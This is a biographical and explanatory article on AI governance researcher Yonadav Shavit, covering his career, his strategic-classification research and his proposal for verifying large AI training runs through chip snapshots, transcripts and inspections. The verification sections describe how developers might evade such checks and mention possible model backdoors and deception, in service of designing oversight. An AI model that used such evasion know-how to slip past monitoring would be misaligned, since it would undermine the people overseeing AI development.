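# Yonadav Shavit: from Harvard computer science to OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation

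## Education, posts and present position

Yonadav Shavit, who goes by Yo, is a computer scientist who works on AI governance, meaning the laws, technical standards, international agreements and company policies that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Since May 2026 he has worked at the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. He works in its AI Resilience programme, which aims to build society's capacity to withstand the risks of AI. Before that he worked on policy at OpenAI. He holds a doctorate from Harvard, where he studied people who change their behaviour to suit an algorithm and, later, ways for an outsider to check how a developer has trained an AI model.

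### Some basic terms

Most of Shavit's policy work concerns neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots and image generators. A neural network uses long chains of arithmetic to turn an input, such as the opening words of a sentence, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word. Its weights are the numbers that determine what it does. They start out more or less random and are set during a training run, in which the computer feeds the network examples from the training data, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats. Large models have billions of weights, and training one takes weeks or months. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, so theft of the weights is a security problem.

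Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train or run a model. Engineers often measure it in arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for language models is that training takes six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Chinchilla, a model that the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2022, had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. A single chip sustaining 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 186 years to do this, while two thousand such chips sharing the work without loss would need about five weeks.

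A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training one has generally taken a great deal of computing power, which comes from physical chips that somebody has to buy, house and power. Data and code are much easier to copy and hide. Some AI governance researchers therefore see chips as the part of AI development that a government can most easily monitor.

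Shavit took up that idea in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title plays on the name of DeepMind's Chinchilla model. He had in mind governments that may need to enforce rules on advanced AI development within their own borders, and countries that may need to verify that the other signatories to an AI agreement are keeping to it.

### MIT, Harvard and Schmidt Futures

Shavit earned a bachelor's degree at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2016 and then a Master of Engineering. His website dates the master's degree to 2018, while MIT's library catalogue dates the thesis to 2017. Leslie Kaelbling, an MIT professor who works on robotics and machine learning, supervised the thesis.

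The thesis, *Learning environment simulators from sparse signals* (2017), is about model-based reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent tries out actions and receives a numerical reward when they turn out well. A model-based agent also learns to predict how its surroundings will respond, so that it can test a plan in this internal simulator before acting. Researchers had mostly trained such simulators on video, by having them predict what the agent would see next. Shavit wanted to train them on much sparser signals, such as the reward itself. Such a simulator does not have to reproduce every visual detail of a scene, but it is difficult to train because a reward carries far less information than a picture.

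In his thesis, he first classified environments by what makes them easier or harder to learn. He then proposed a design that learned only by predicting rewards and analysed how it performed on illustrative problems. A second design added a sparse set of "features" extracted from the environment. The thesis is entirely technical machine learning and doesn't address policy.

Shavit's doctoral advisers at Harvard were Cynthia Dwork and Ariel Procaccia. Dwork co-invented differential privacy, a mathematical standard for publishing statistics without exposing the individuals behind them, and was an early theorist of fairness in algorithms. Procaccia works on problems in both computer science and economics, such as how to divide goods fairly or combine people's votes. Both fields concern how formal procedures treat the people subject to them. Shavit's Harvard papers on strategic agents, people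 who adjust their behaviour to get a better decision from an algorithm, are closely related to this work.

Before finishing his doctorate, he spent 2021–2022 working on AI policy at Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture of Wendy Schmidt and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. He received the doctorate in 2023. Both dates come from an event notice at the University of Pennsylvania, SNF Paideia's *Fire PIT Chat with Yo Shavit, Frontier AI Safety Policy Lead, OpenAI*. By his own account, the thesis came after Schmidt Futures and dealt with how to verify claims about large-scale AI training that bear on national security. The *Chinchilla* paper, dated March 2023 and listing him at Harvard, deals with the same problem.

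### OpenAI

The sources give three job titles for Shavit at OpenAI but establish the order of only two. The fullest account is his own, in *Yonadav Shavit (Yo)*, a profile for MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers. He wrote that he had been at OpenAI for two years, first as a technical policy researcher and then on the national security policy team, with the formal title of Member of the Policy Staff. The profile is undated, but it uses a name that a US government body adopted only in June 2025, so he must have written or revised it after that.

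The third title, Frontier AI Safety Policy Lead, comes from the Pennsylvania notice. SNF Paideia described the job as working out what OpenAI's latest technical breakthroughs meant for public policy. It is not clear whether he held that title before he joined the national security team or while he was on it.

On the national security team, by his account, he led OpenAI's dealings with three outside bodies:

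- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's main point of contact with AI companies for testing their models, with an emphasis on national security risks. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a British government research organisation that tests advanced models for serious risks and studies ways to reduce them.
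- The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body through which the leading developers work on common safety practices. Its founding members were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. With philanthropic partners they also backed a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* recounts.

In that job, he represented OpenAI in talks with two governments and with its direct competitors. He also helped write the updated Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for testing models for severe risks and setting the safeguards they need, and he was an author of the company's paper on governing AI agents. "Led" and "helped write" are his own descriptions of his role, from a short professional biography, and it is hard to tell from them which decisions were his.

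### The move to the OpenAI Foundation

In May 2026 Shavit left OpenAI to join the OpenAI Foundation's AI Resilience programme. He said he moved because little time is left to prepare for superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything.

Newer evidence leaves little doubt that Shavit now works at the OpenAI Foundation, although many profiles, including the two above, still place him at OpenAI. His own X profile puts him at the Foundation, and the acknowledgements of Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*, the June 2026 post that introduced the programme, list him next to Foundation staff such as Jeff Arnold, its director of operations, and Jacob Trefethen, who runs its life sciences programme. The acknowledgements give no job titles or employers, so on their own they would show only that he contributed. His exact role remains unclear.

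Wojciech Zaremba, who heads the programme, is an OpenAI co-founder and, like Shavit, came to the programme from inside the company. According to Sources' *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, he led OpenAI's early robotics work and started the team behind what became its reasoning models. He left frontier research for the Foundation in March 2026.

The two organisations are legally separate but closely linked. A reorganisation completed in October 2025 turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received a stake worth $130 billion at the time, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). The Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace any of them at any time. In June 2026 every Foundation director except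 Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, also had a vote on the company's board. Those with a vote included Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee, which reviews OpenAI's models and can demand fixes or delays before a release.

The OpenAI Foundation describes itself as operating independently of the company. That is hard to square with the overlap between the boards, which watchdog groups have criticised, and with an endowment that consists of a single stake in OpenAI. It matters for Shavit's programme in a practical way, because staff there recommend grants and the board decides on them. Most of the people who approve spending on AI's risks thus also oversee a company whose products add to those risks. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation brought in a director with a record of questioning the industry's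 safeguards, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend.)

### What AI Resilience funds

Zaremba argues for the programme by comparing AI with fire and electricity, which both did great harm before societies developed protections such as fire brigades, building codes, insulated wiring, circuit breakers and independent testing laboratories. He wrote that the early OpenAI team thought a good outcome from AI depended mainly on solving alignment. He now regards alignment as one part of a larger task that also needs independent research, public infrastructure and coordination across the industry. He acknowledges that the comparison is weak because societies took millennia to become resilient to fire and decades to become resilient to electricity, but have only years for AI. Shavit moved for much the same reason.

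The programme has four areas:

| Area | The worry | What the Foundation plans to support |
|---|---|---|
| Bio-resilience | AI could make it easier for malicious people to design dangerous pathogens | Defences that work whatever the pathogen, such as protective equipment and indoor air cleaning; earlier detection of outbreaks; tighter access to materials and expertise |
| Cyber-resilience | AI speeds up attacks on computer systems as well as their defence | Help for important organisations that cannot pay for strong defences themselves |
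| AI model safety | Models could deceive people or pursue goals their makers did not intend | Independent testing, public means of verifying that companies deploy models safely, and alignment research |
| Young people | Little is known about how AI affects children's learning, development and relationships | Independent research, as a basis for safety standards and product design |

The list has grown quickly. It had three areas, not including cybersecurity, when the Foundation's chair, Taylor, announced Zaremba's appointment in March 2026 in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*. A later Foundation job advertisement, *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, also includes the future of the economy in the team's work, although the Foundation runs a separate programme on jobs.

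In June 2026 Zaremba said the first round of AI Resilience grants would total more than $130 million. The Foundation was still finalising the grants, and Inside Philanthropy reported later that month that it had not yet paid them. The total is roughly an eighth of the $1 billion or more that the Foundation expected to invest across all its programmes within a year. The Foundation has also committed $25 billion to AI resilience and curing diseases together, but has not published how it will divide the money between them.

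The recipients of the first AI Resilience grants are harder to identify. The OpenAI Foundation has since announced the 2026 grantees of its People-First AI Fund, which supports community organisations, but its recent news headlines include no such list for AI Resilience. After Christiano had joined the board, the Foundation's home page still showed the June post as the programme's latest news. Nothing on that page connects Shavit with a particular grant.

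According to the OpenAI Foundation's job listings, the team he joined is small, and part of it works on obtaining AI resources for grantees. Lennart Heim, a researcher known for his work on compute and AI policy, directs that part. The foundation's *Program Officer, AI Resources* manages the relationship with OpenAI, obtains access to its models, and possibly buys or rents compute from other suppliers. The programme therefore depends on OpenAI for some of its tools as well as for its endowment. The foundation has also advertised for a Program Director, AI Verification. The title is close to the subject of Shavit's doctoral thesis, but the listing does not mention him.

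## Harvard research on people who adapt to algorithms

When a lender or school publishes the rule it uses to score people, those people have a reason to change whatever the rule measures. A borrower who pays off old debt gets a better credit score and also becomes more likely to repay a new loan, while opening extra credit accounts may raise the score without making the borrower any safer to lend to. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) calls a response "improvement" if it raises the true outcome and "gaming" if it raises only the score.

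Strategic classification is the study of prediction rules whose subjects respond to them. Researchers in the field had mostly treated every response as gaming and looked for rules that could withstand it. As a doctoral student, Shavit co-wrote two papers that treat people's ability to respond as potentially useful. The 2019 paper is about what a person should do when facing an existing rule, and the 2020 paper is about how to choose a rule when people will respond to it. The people in both papers act openly, while the developers in his later work may try to hide a training run.

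### Choosing a rule by experiment

*Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) uses car insurance as its main example. Insurers often charge less to drivers who have completed a driving course. If the course teaches nothing and only careful drivers usually bother to enrol, a careless driver who enrols for the discount will have as many accidents as before. If the course does teach safer driving, the discount reduces accidents and the insurer pays fewer claims, so it gains by telling customers how it sets prices.

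Their model has four parts:

- Each person starts with a list of features x, such as exam marks or years of driving. The decision-maker sees only some of them.
- The decision-maker publishes a list of weights w. A person's score is the sum of the visible features, each multiplied by its weight.
- People can put effort a into various actions. Each action costs a²/2, so every extra unit of effort costs more than the last. An "effort conversion matrix" M records how far each action moves each feature, and one action can move several. Buying a new car, for instance, raises both the vehicle's safety rating and the cost of replacing it.
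- The true outcome is also a weighted sum of features, including the hidden ones, plus random noise. Neither side knows these true weights.

Each person chooses the actions that give the highest score minus cost. The marginal cost of an action equals the effort already put into it, so people add effort until the marginal cost equals the points that one more unit would earn. In matrix form, effort is a = Mᵀw and the features change by MMᵀw, with the weights on hidden features set to zero. Everyone who responds makes the same change, whatever their starting point. The model also allows for a share of people who ignore the rule.

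A simplified case has two features and two actions, each of which moves one feature by one point per unit of effort. The true outcome depends only on feature 1. Feature 1 could be knowledge of a subject, and feature 2 a knack for guessing on multiple-choice tests.

| Published weights | Rise in feature 1 | Rise in feature 2 | Cost to the person | Rise in score | Rise in true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
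| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Weights of (1, 1) bring no more real improvement than (1, 0), but they take people twice as much effort and produce a score that overstates the improvement by a point.

### Three aims and three algorithms

A decision-maker might want a rule that causes real improvement, one that predicts accurately after people have adapted, or one that matches the true weights. Shavit and colleagues give a separate algorithm for each aim.

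A teacher, for example, may care most about how much students learn. To find the rule that raises outcomes most, the decision-maker first sets all the weights to zero and records the average outcome. It then rewards one feature at a time, each time with a new group of people, and subtracts the first average from the new one. In the table the differences are 1 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2, so the algorithm returns (1, 0). With d visible features this takes d + 1 rounds, which can run at the same time on separate groups. The decision-maker doesn't need to know M or the number of hidden features. Larger weights would always induce more effort, so the algorithm considers only rules whose squared weights add up to at most 1. The rule (1, 1) would have to shrink to about (0.71, 0.71), which raises the outcome by only 0.71, compared with 1 for (1, 0).

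An insurer may care more about accuracy, since it loses money if it charges too little and customers if it charges too much. If people's changes are uncorrelated with their starting features, the prediction error is the sum of the error on people before they change and the error in predicting the effect of their changes. The second part is harder to minimize because the weights affect both the changes and the prediction. In the simplified case, weights (w₁, w₂) raise the score by w₁² + w₂² and the outcome by w₁. These increases are equal only on the circle whose diameter runs from (0, 0) to (1, 0). Inside the circle, the score understates the effect of adapting, and the error surface can have local minima where a search gets stuck. Outside it, the surface is convex, so a search that keeps moving downhill will find the minimum.

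With more features, the circle becomes an ellipse. Inside the ellipse, the algorithm replaces the error with the simpler error on people who have not adapted. It then searches by publishing rules and measuring how well they predict. The method is guaranteed to work only if the rule that best fits the original data overstates the effect of adapting. A decision-maker can correct an overestimate by lowering weights, but correcting an underestimate requires raising them by unknown amounts.

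The last aim is to estimate the true weights, which could help in designing other policies. Ordinary regression can't separate the effects of features that barely vary or always vary together. The algorithm therefore measures how people respond to a reward for each feature, finds the rule that would produce the most informative data, publishes that rule, and runs a regression on the results. It works only if the decision-maker can see every feature that affects the outcome.

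When some features are hidden, the aims can conflict. In the paper's toy example, an insurer sees whether customers own a car, drive a minivan or hold a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively they drive. Only the licence and defensive driving reduce accident costs. Buying a car makes people drive more defensively, while learning to ride a motorcycle makes them more reckless. The paper's formula for the best outcomes therefore rewards car ownership, which has no direct effect on accidents, and penalises the licence, which does reduce them. Driving a minivan helps predict accident costs because minivan drivers are often careful parents, but buying one for the discount doesn't make anyone a safer driver.

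"Causal Strategic Linear Regression" states that when every feature is visible, the true weights satisfy all three aims at once. That is too strong, because the paper's own formula for the outcome-maximising rule also depends on how easily people can change each feature. If two features matter equally but a unit of effort moves the second twice as far, the best rule of fixed length gives the second feature four times the weight of the first.

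### The hardness result

Miller and colleagues had proved that designing incentives for improvement is at least as hard as working out which variables cause which. They supposed that a procedure could always find a rule that induces improvement or determine that none exists. For example, programming skill and contributions to open-source software might be causally linked, with skill as the outcome to improve and contributions as the only variable people can change directly. If the procedure finds a rule that raises skill, then contributions cause skill; otherwise, skill causes contributions. Applying the procedure to each link would reveal the direction of every link in the causal graph, which is generally impossible from passively collected data.

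Shavit and colleagues avoid this problem by collecting data actively. Publishing a rule that rewards one feature is an experiment, because it changes people's behaviour and lets the decision-maker observe the effect on outcomes. The two papers are compatible, because Miller and colleagues wrote that their results were "not hardness results per se" and noted that experiments can reveal causal direction.

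While the experiments run, however, the decision-maker scores real people by rules it knows to be poor, such as a credit score based on a single feature, and accuracy drops. Each round also has to wait for outcomes, so Shavit and colleagues recommend the method for outcomes that are known quickly, such as short-term creditworthiness, rather than long-term professional success. They also assume that new people arrive every round.

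### Advice for people facing a black box

*Extracting Incentives From Black-Box Decisions* (Shavit and Moses, 2019) examines which actions a given model rewards, without considering the true outcome. An outsider can study any type of model this way, including a neural network, and needs only to submit inputs and see the scores. The question is legally relevant in the United States, where credit raters must tell consumers up to four key factors that hurt their score.

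One common way to explain a complicated model is through its gradient, the direction in which a small change in someone's features would raise the score fastest. The paper's first example shows how this can mislead. On a graph of the score, a person stands between a low peak nearby on the left and a higher one further away on the right. They should go left if they have time for two steps or fewer, but right if they have time for three or more, even though their score would fall at first. The gradient points left in both cases, so it misleads someone who has time to take three or more steps.

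Advice to follow the gradient can fail even when raising a feature never lowers the score, because the steepest path may curve and take more steps than necessary. Shavit and Moses proved that, when people can move freely in any direction, following the gradient is always best only if the paths of steepest ascent are straight lines. Linear and logistic regression meet that condition, but many neural networks and random forests (models that combine many decision trees) do not.

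They recast the question as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of planning. The state is the person's circumstances and the time or money they have left. Each action leads to a new state, possibly with some randomness. The reward is zero until the resources run out, and then equals the score. The best advice is the first step of the best plan, which existing planning software can approximate.

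To study credit scores, they sent about six million queries to an online score estimator run by FICO, the US credit-scoring company, and modelled realistic monthly choices such as opening a card, paying down debt or declaring bankruptcy. They compared planning ahead with a "greedy" policy of always taking the action with the best immediate effect.

- For an average household with no debt, the greedy policy opened at most one card, because a second would lower the score at first. Given enough months, the planner opened several cards early and ended with a higher score.
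- For a household with a sudden $10,000 debt, the greedy policy skipped a payment, and the interest forced it into bankruptcy in the second month. Given more than one month, the planner declared bankruptcy at once and began rebuilding the score.

The bankruptcy advice is good for the score, which is all the method considers, and could still be bad for the household.

The recidivism experiment used a random forest trained on data that the news organisation ProPublica had published about COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool used in US courts. The model predicted whether an arrested person would be rearrested for a violent crime within two years. Planning matched or beat the greedy policy in every setting. Removing race and gender from the model made it easier, on average, for people to lower their risk score, and black men gained most.

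This result is weaker than the credit one because the experiment allowed actions that nobody can take after an arrest, including changing the type of crime and reducing the number of prior convictions. It measures how much the score depends on features other than race and gender, but gives little evidence of what defendants could achieve. The paper's credit test shows the same problem when it uses similarly crude actions, since the resulting plan for an indebted household was to have less debt.

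### Later research

Later researchers have relaxed several of the 2020 paper's assumptions, usually by adding others. In *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*, Harris, Ngo and colleagues (2021) estimate the true weights even when a hidden factor, such as a student's family background, affects both test scores and college grades. They use changes in the published rule as an "instrument", something that shifts the features but affects the outcome only through them. A university can apply the method to records of past rule changes or make small adjustments to its current rule, which is much less disruptive than scoring applicants on one feature at a time. In a partly synthetic admissions test, ordinary regression wrongly found that SAT scores cause better college grades, and the new method did not. But the method assumes that people can't change the hidden factor, so it would fail in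 the car-insurance example, where a discount for car owners also changes how defensively they drive.

In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) study yes-or-no decisions and replace the linear outcome with any probability that never falls as a weighted sum of features rises. Instead of running trials on people, they assume that the relationship between features and outcomes in the old data still holds after people change their features. If a driving course attracts careful drivers but teaches nothing, their method would wrongly count a careless driver who enrols as improved. The trials in the 2020 paper are meant to catch this kind of mistake.

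In *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) used a model in which outcomes can also be nonlinear. They proved that a rule using only causal features can avoid all errors after people adapt, if people are willing to make large enough changes and hidden factors make the outcome uncertain only within a limited range. The rule works by being so demanding that borderline applicants improve until they clearly qualify. A decision-maker still has to find out which features are causal.

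A user study in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) found evidence against the assumption that people respond perfectly. Participants tended to underestimate the most important feature and overestimate the least important one, even though they had information about the weights. The bias was worse when there were more features or the weights were more uneven. This matters for the outcome-maximising algorithm, which adds up people's responses to one-feature rules and assumes they will respond to the combined rule in the same way.

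None of this work has yet had a convincing test in practice. The 2020 paper contains proofs but no experiments, and Góis and colleagues used synthetic data. Podimata (2025) wrote in a survey, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, that the field still needed a concrete application where researchers could deploy these algorithms and compare them with alternatives.

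## Checking how AI models are trained

Shavit's best-known paper, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way for governments to check whether a developer has broken agreed rules on training large AI models. The title refers to detecting a training run as large as the one that produced DeepMind's Chinchilla model.

### The same chips for every model

An inspector can see that a data centre is full of AI chips, but not what the chips are doing. A company training a medical model and a criminal group training a model to break into computers could use identical hardware and differ only in their code and data. A government that can't tell them apart may restrict both. Shavit gave the example of the United States, which banned sales of high-performance chips to China in October 2022, partly because it feared that buyers would use them to develop weapons or abuse human rights. If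 the two governments could agree on permitted uses and check that Chinese companies kept to them, the United States might be able to lift some of those restrictions.

Nuclear power posed a similar problem, because the centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs if they run for longer in a different configuration. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries keep their commitments. Shavit credited this system with helping to limit nuclear weapons to nine countries while 33 use nuclear power. The comparison is good evidence that rival states will accept inspections when they benefit from them. It is weaker technically, because inspectors can measure uranium, whereas a trained model is a file that its owner can copy.

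In the paper, the "Prover" trains a model and the "Verifier" checks the training. The Verifier could be a national regulator, a foreign government or an international body. Shavit assumed that the Prover would break the rules only if it could still appear to comply. A Prover that refused inspection would therefore reveal that it was breaking the rules.

### Snapshots, transcripts and a register of chips

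A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split its weights across many chips. In Shavit's design, each chip's firmware (the low-level software that controls the hardware) pauses the chip at random moments and copies the weights in its memory, creating a weight snapshot. The timing is random because the Prover could otherwise swap in harmless weights just before a snapshot.

The Prover keeps the snapshot, and the chip stores only its hash, a short digital fingerprint. The Prover can't alter the snapshot later undetected, because the hash would no longer match. The hash does not reveal the weights. Chipmakers would also have to ensure that chips run only approved firmware. Nvidia has used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards.

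A fragment of a model's weights reveals little on its own, so the Prover must also keep a training transcript containing the training data in order, the settings, and full copies of the weights from various points in the run. The Verifier then checks whether the training recorded in the transcript would have produced the snapshot.

Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so the Verifier checks only a few short stretches. For each one, it starts from a saved copy of the weights, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the next saved copy. The two only have to be close, because tiny hardware differences change the result even when the steps are repeated faithfully. Shavit took this spot check from earlier research on proving who owns a model.

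His problem is harder than proving ownership, because the Prover knows how the model was really trained and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than it spent on the original training. He suggested making the Prover commit to its data and settings before training starts, by having the chip log a hash of them. At that point the Prover doesn't know which weights the chip will later record, so it can't prepare a false history that leads to them. The Verifier could also keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does.

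None of this works if the Prover owns chips that the Verifier doesn't know about. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. Shavit proposed that governments jointly monitor those factories, follow each chip to its buyer and keep a register of owners. Inspectors would then pick chips from the register at random, check their serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. The physical inspection matters because an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its security features, but usually damages it in the process. Owners who don't want inspectors in their data centres could send the servers to a neutral site.

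Once the Verifier has confirmed a transcript, it can check rules about:

- the total compute used in training
- the training data, such as whether it included code for attacking computer systems
- the training method, such as how much of it was reinforcement learning
- the finished model's scores on tests of dangerous abilities

Governments could use this information to enforce reporting requirements, to ban certain runs or require approval for them, or to make developers add safety measures to a risky model.

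To protect trade secrets, the Prover at first gives the Verifier only hashes of the transcript. The Prover then loads the real data and weights onto a "trusted cluster", a group of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The cluster confirms that these match the hashes, runs the detailed tests and reports whether the Prover passed. Shavit warned that such clusters could be hard to maintain, since they need hardware similar enough to the Prover's to repeat its training.

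### How many chips to inspect

The Verifier doesn't have to inspect every chip, because a single incriminating snapshot is enough. Suppose 1% of a Prover's chips took part in a forbidden run and inspecting any of them would reveal it. The probability that a randomly chosen chip wasn't involved is 0.99, so the probability that 300 random inspections all miss the run is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. With 600 inspections, it falls to about 0.2%. These figures depend on the share of chips involved, however many chips the Prover has. If only 0.1% took part, the Verifier would need about 3,000 inspections to reduce the chance of missing the run to 5%.

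Shavit's full formula allows for chips that took part but never saved a snapshot. He assumed that each chip saves snapshots at random times, once every ten days on average. A chip that spends 30 days on the run then has a 95% chance (1 − e⁻³) of saving at least one. In the example, allowing for chips that save none raises the probability that 300 inspections miss the run from 4.9% to 5.7%.

A Prover might try to hide a training run by using fewer chips for longer. Each round of inspections would then be less likely to include one of those chips, but there would be more rounds during the run. Shavit calculated that making a run up to 100 times longer would reduce the chance of detection by less than 5%.

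By these calculations, if a Prover owns 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the Verifier needs about 13,300 inspections a year for a 90% chance of catching a Chinchilla-sized training run within a month. Catching a run about 220 times larger takes only about 60 inspections a year, because it uses a large share of the chips. The system is best at catching the largest runs, which Shavit considered the most likely to produce dangerous new abilities.

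He also estimated how many inspectors a worldwide system would need. He assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a forbidden run of 10²⁵ operations, about 17 times Chinchilla's. Catching such a run would take roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year, or 232 inspectors if each handled 1,000. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. For a run of fixed size, however, the workload grows with the number and speed of the world's chips. The guarantee also applies only to runs at least twice the legal limit, since a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit isn't proof of a violation.

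### Testing a transcript

Shavit left open how to tell a genuine transcript from a forged one. Four months later, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed and tested a partial solution.

The test relies on the fact that a model predicts a passage it has just trained on better than similar text it has never seen. Choi and colleagues measured this by subtracting the model's error on the passage from its average error on unseen text. On average, the difference was greatest in the first copy of the weights saved after the model saw the passage, then gradually faded. A Verifier can therefore look for a jump in this difference at the point where the transcript places each batch of data. If there is no jump, the Prover probably didn't train on that data at that time. The test takes much less computation than repeating the training, because the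 Verifier only has to run the saved models on a small sample.

They also proposed requiring the Prover to generate the random starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. This rule is meant to stop the Prover from choosing convenient starting weights or arranging the data to steer training towards a chosen result. Changing even one bit of the data would produce a completely different order, so a second dataset would not fit the saved weights.

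For the main experiments, they trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text. They also examined three Pythia models, with 70 million to 1 billion weights, because the research group EleutherAI had published the exact order of the models' training data. The memory effect grew stronger in larger models but seemed weaker near the end of training.

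They then simulated several kinds of cheating:

- When the transcript joined two separate runs together, the weights jumped abruptly at the join and the model had no memory of the data before it.
- When the Prover invented intermediate weights to smooth over such a jump, the memory test exposed them using only 1% of the data.
- When the Prover left out data that it claimed to have used, the memory test flagged even small omissions. The Verifier would then have to repeat that part of the training to confirm them.
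- When the Prover secretly added data, the memory test failed, because the Verifier can't test for data it doesn't know about. Repeating the affected part of the training did reveal the addition, and an unusually large change in the weights showed where to look.

The new tests use about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting any repeated training. That is close to the 1% overhead Shavit had suggested developers would accept much more readily than 20%.

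A Prover could still add a modest amount of data in a few places or make small direct changes to the weights. The tests therefore can't show that a developer respected copyright or that a model has no backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Combining several kinds of cheating might also defeat them. Choi and colleagues offered no proof of security and called their tests an "opening proposal".

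The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the rule about data order requires the Prover to have all the data in advance, and in reinforcement learning the model generates much of it during training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists the same limitation. The limitation matters more now than in 2023, because developers have come to rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train models that reason step by step.

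### Objections to the design

Shavit discussed most of the obvious objections himself:

| Objection | His answer |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of thousands of AI chips already in use may lack the necessary security features. | They will matter less as newer chips become more powerful. Until then, they limit how small a run the system can reliably detect. |
| Small training runs can also produce harmful models, such as vision systems for terrorist drones. | The system covers only large runs. Policing people's own computers would be unacceptable, and the narrow scope makes the system harder for authoritarian governments to abuse. |
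| Once a model exists, people can copy its weights undetected and run it on ordinary hardware. | This is a major problem that needs other laws. The system aims to control whether and how developers create the most dangerous models in the first place. |
| The most capable models may stop needing large-scale training on specialised chips. | Experts disagree, but companies' growing investment suggests that they expect to need more compute. Governments could lower the size limit, or monitor data centres and networking equipment instead. |
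| Important technical parts do not exist yet. | The design identifies the problems that researchers need to solve. If some prove unsolvable, governments will have to change it or accept weaker guarantees. |

The answer about older chips has become less convincing, because companies have bought enormous numbers of chips without the logging system since 2023. Shavit warned that delay would leave more chips without it.

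Governments might want to exempt small data centres from monitoring, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that progress in distributed training could let a developer combine many small clusters for one large training run. Shavit's design covers runs split between data centres, as long as the chips in each are on the register and inspectors can sample them.

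Shavit gave less attention in the paper to the most damaging problem. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and he knew of no straightforward way for the firmware to recognise when a chip is training a neural network. Until someone finds one, he wrote, some chips would have to be exempt. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that the Prover allows the Verifier to monitor, and the Prover could do its forbidden training on the rest. He hoped that Verifiers could gradually press Provers to let them monitor more chips.

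### Later proposals and first pilots

Interest in such checks has grown as AI companies have started to discuss slowing down together. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a signatory, proposed that developers agree on "common limits" for their models until researchers can better understand and monitor AI, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026).

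Recent designs often keep Shavit's random sampling and secure checking but rely less on chips to report their own activity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), three of whose five authors had commented on Shavit's 2023 paper before he published it, combines chip logs with five other layers of checks: devices that record data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think chip logs could reveal the most, but existing chips may need replacing and a government might not trust a foreign supplier's hardware. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest. The technical layers could probably be evaded until researchers make substantial progress.

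*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replaces chip logs with network taps, devices that record the traffic between machines. The Prover commits to these records in advance, and the Verifier checks a random sample on isolated computers. Because engineers could add taps to existing data centres, this approach handles older chips better than Shavit's.

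Researchers have also revisited zero-knowledge proofs, which Shavit dismissed as impractical. A zero-knowledge proof uses cryptography to prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. With such a proof, a developer could show that it followed the rules without needing a trusted cluster, but in 2023 these proofs were far too slow for training large models. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that they can now work at that scale.

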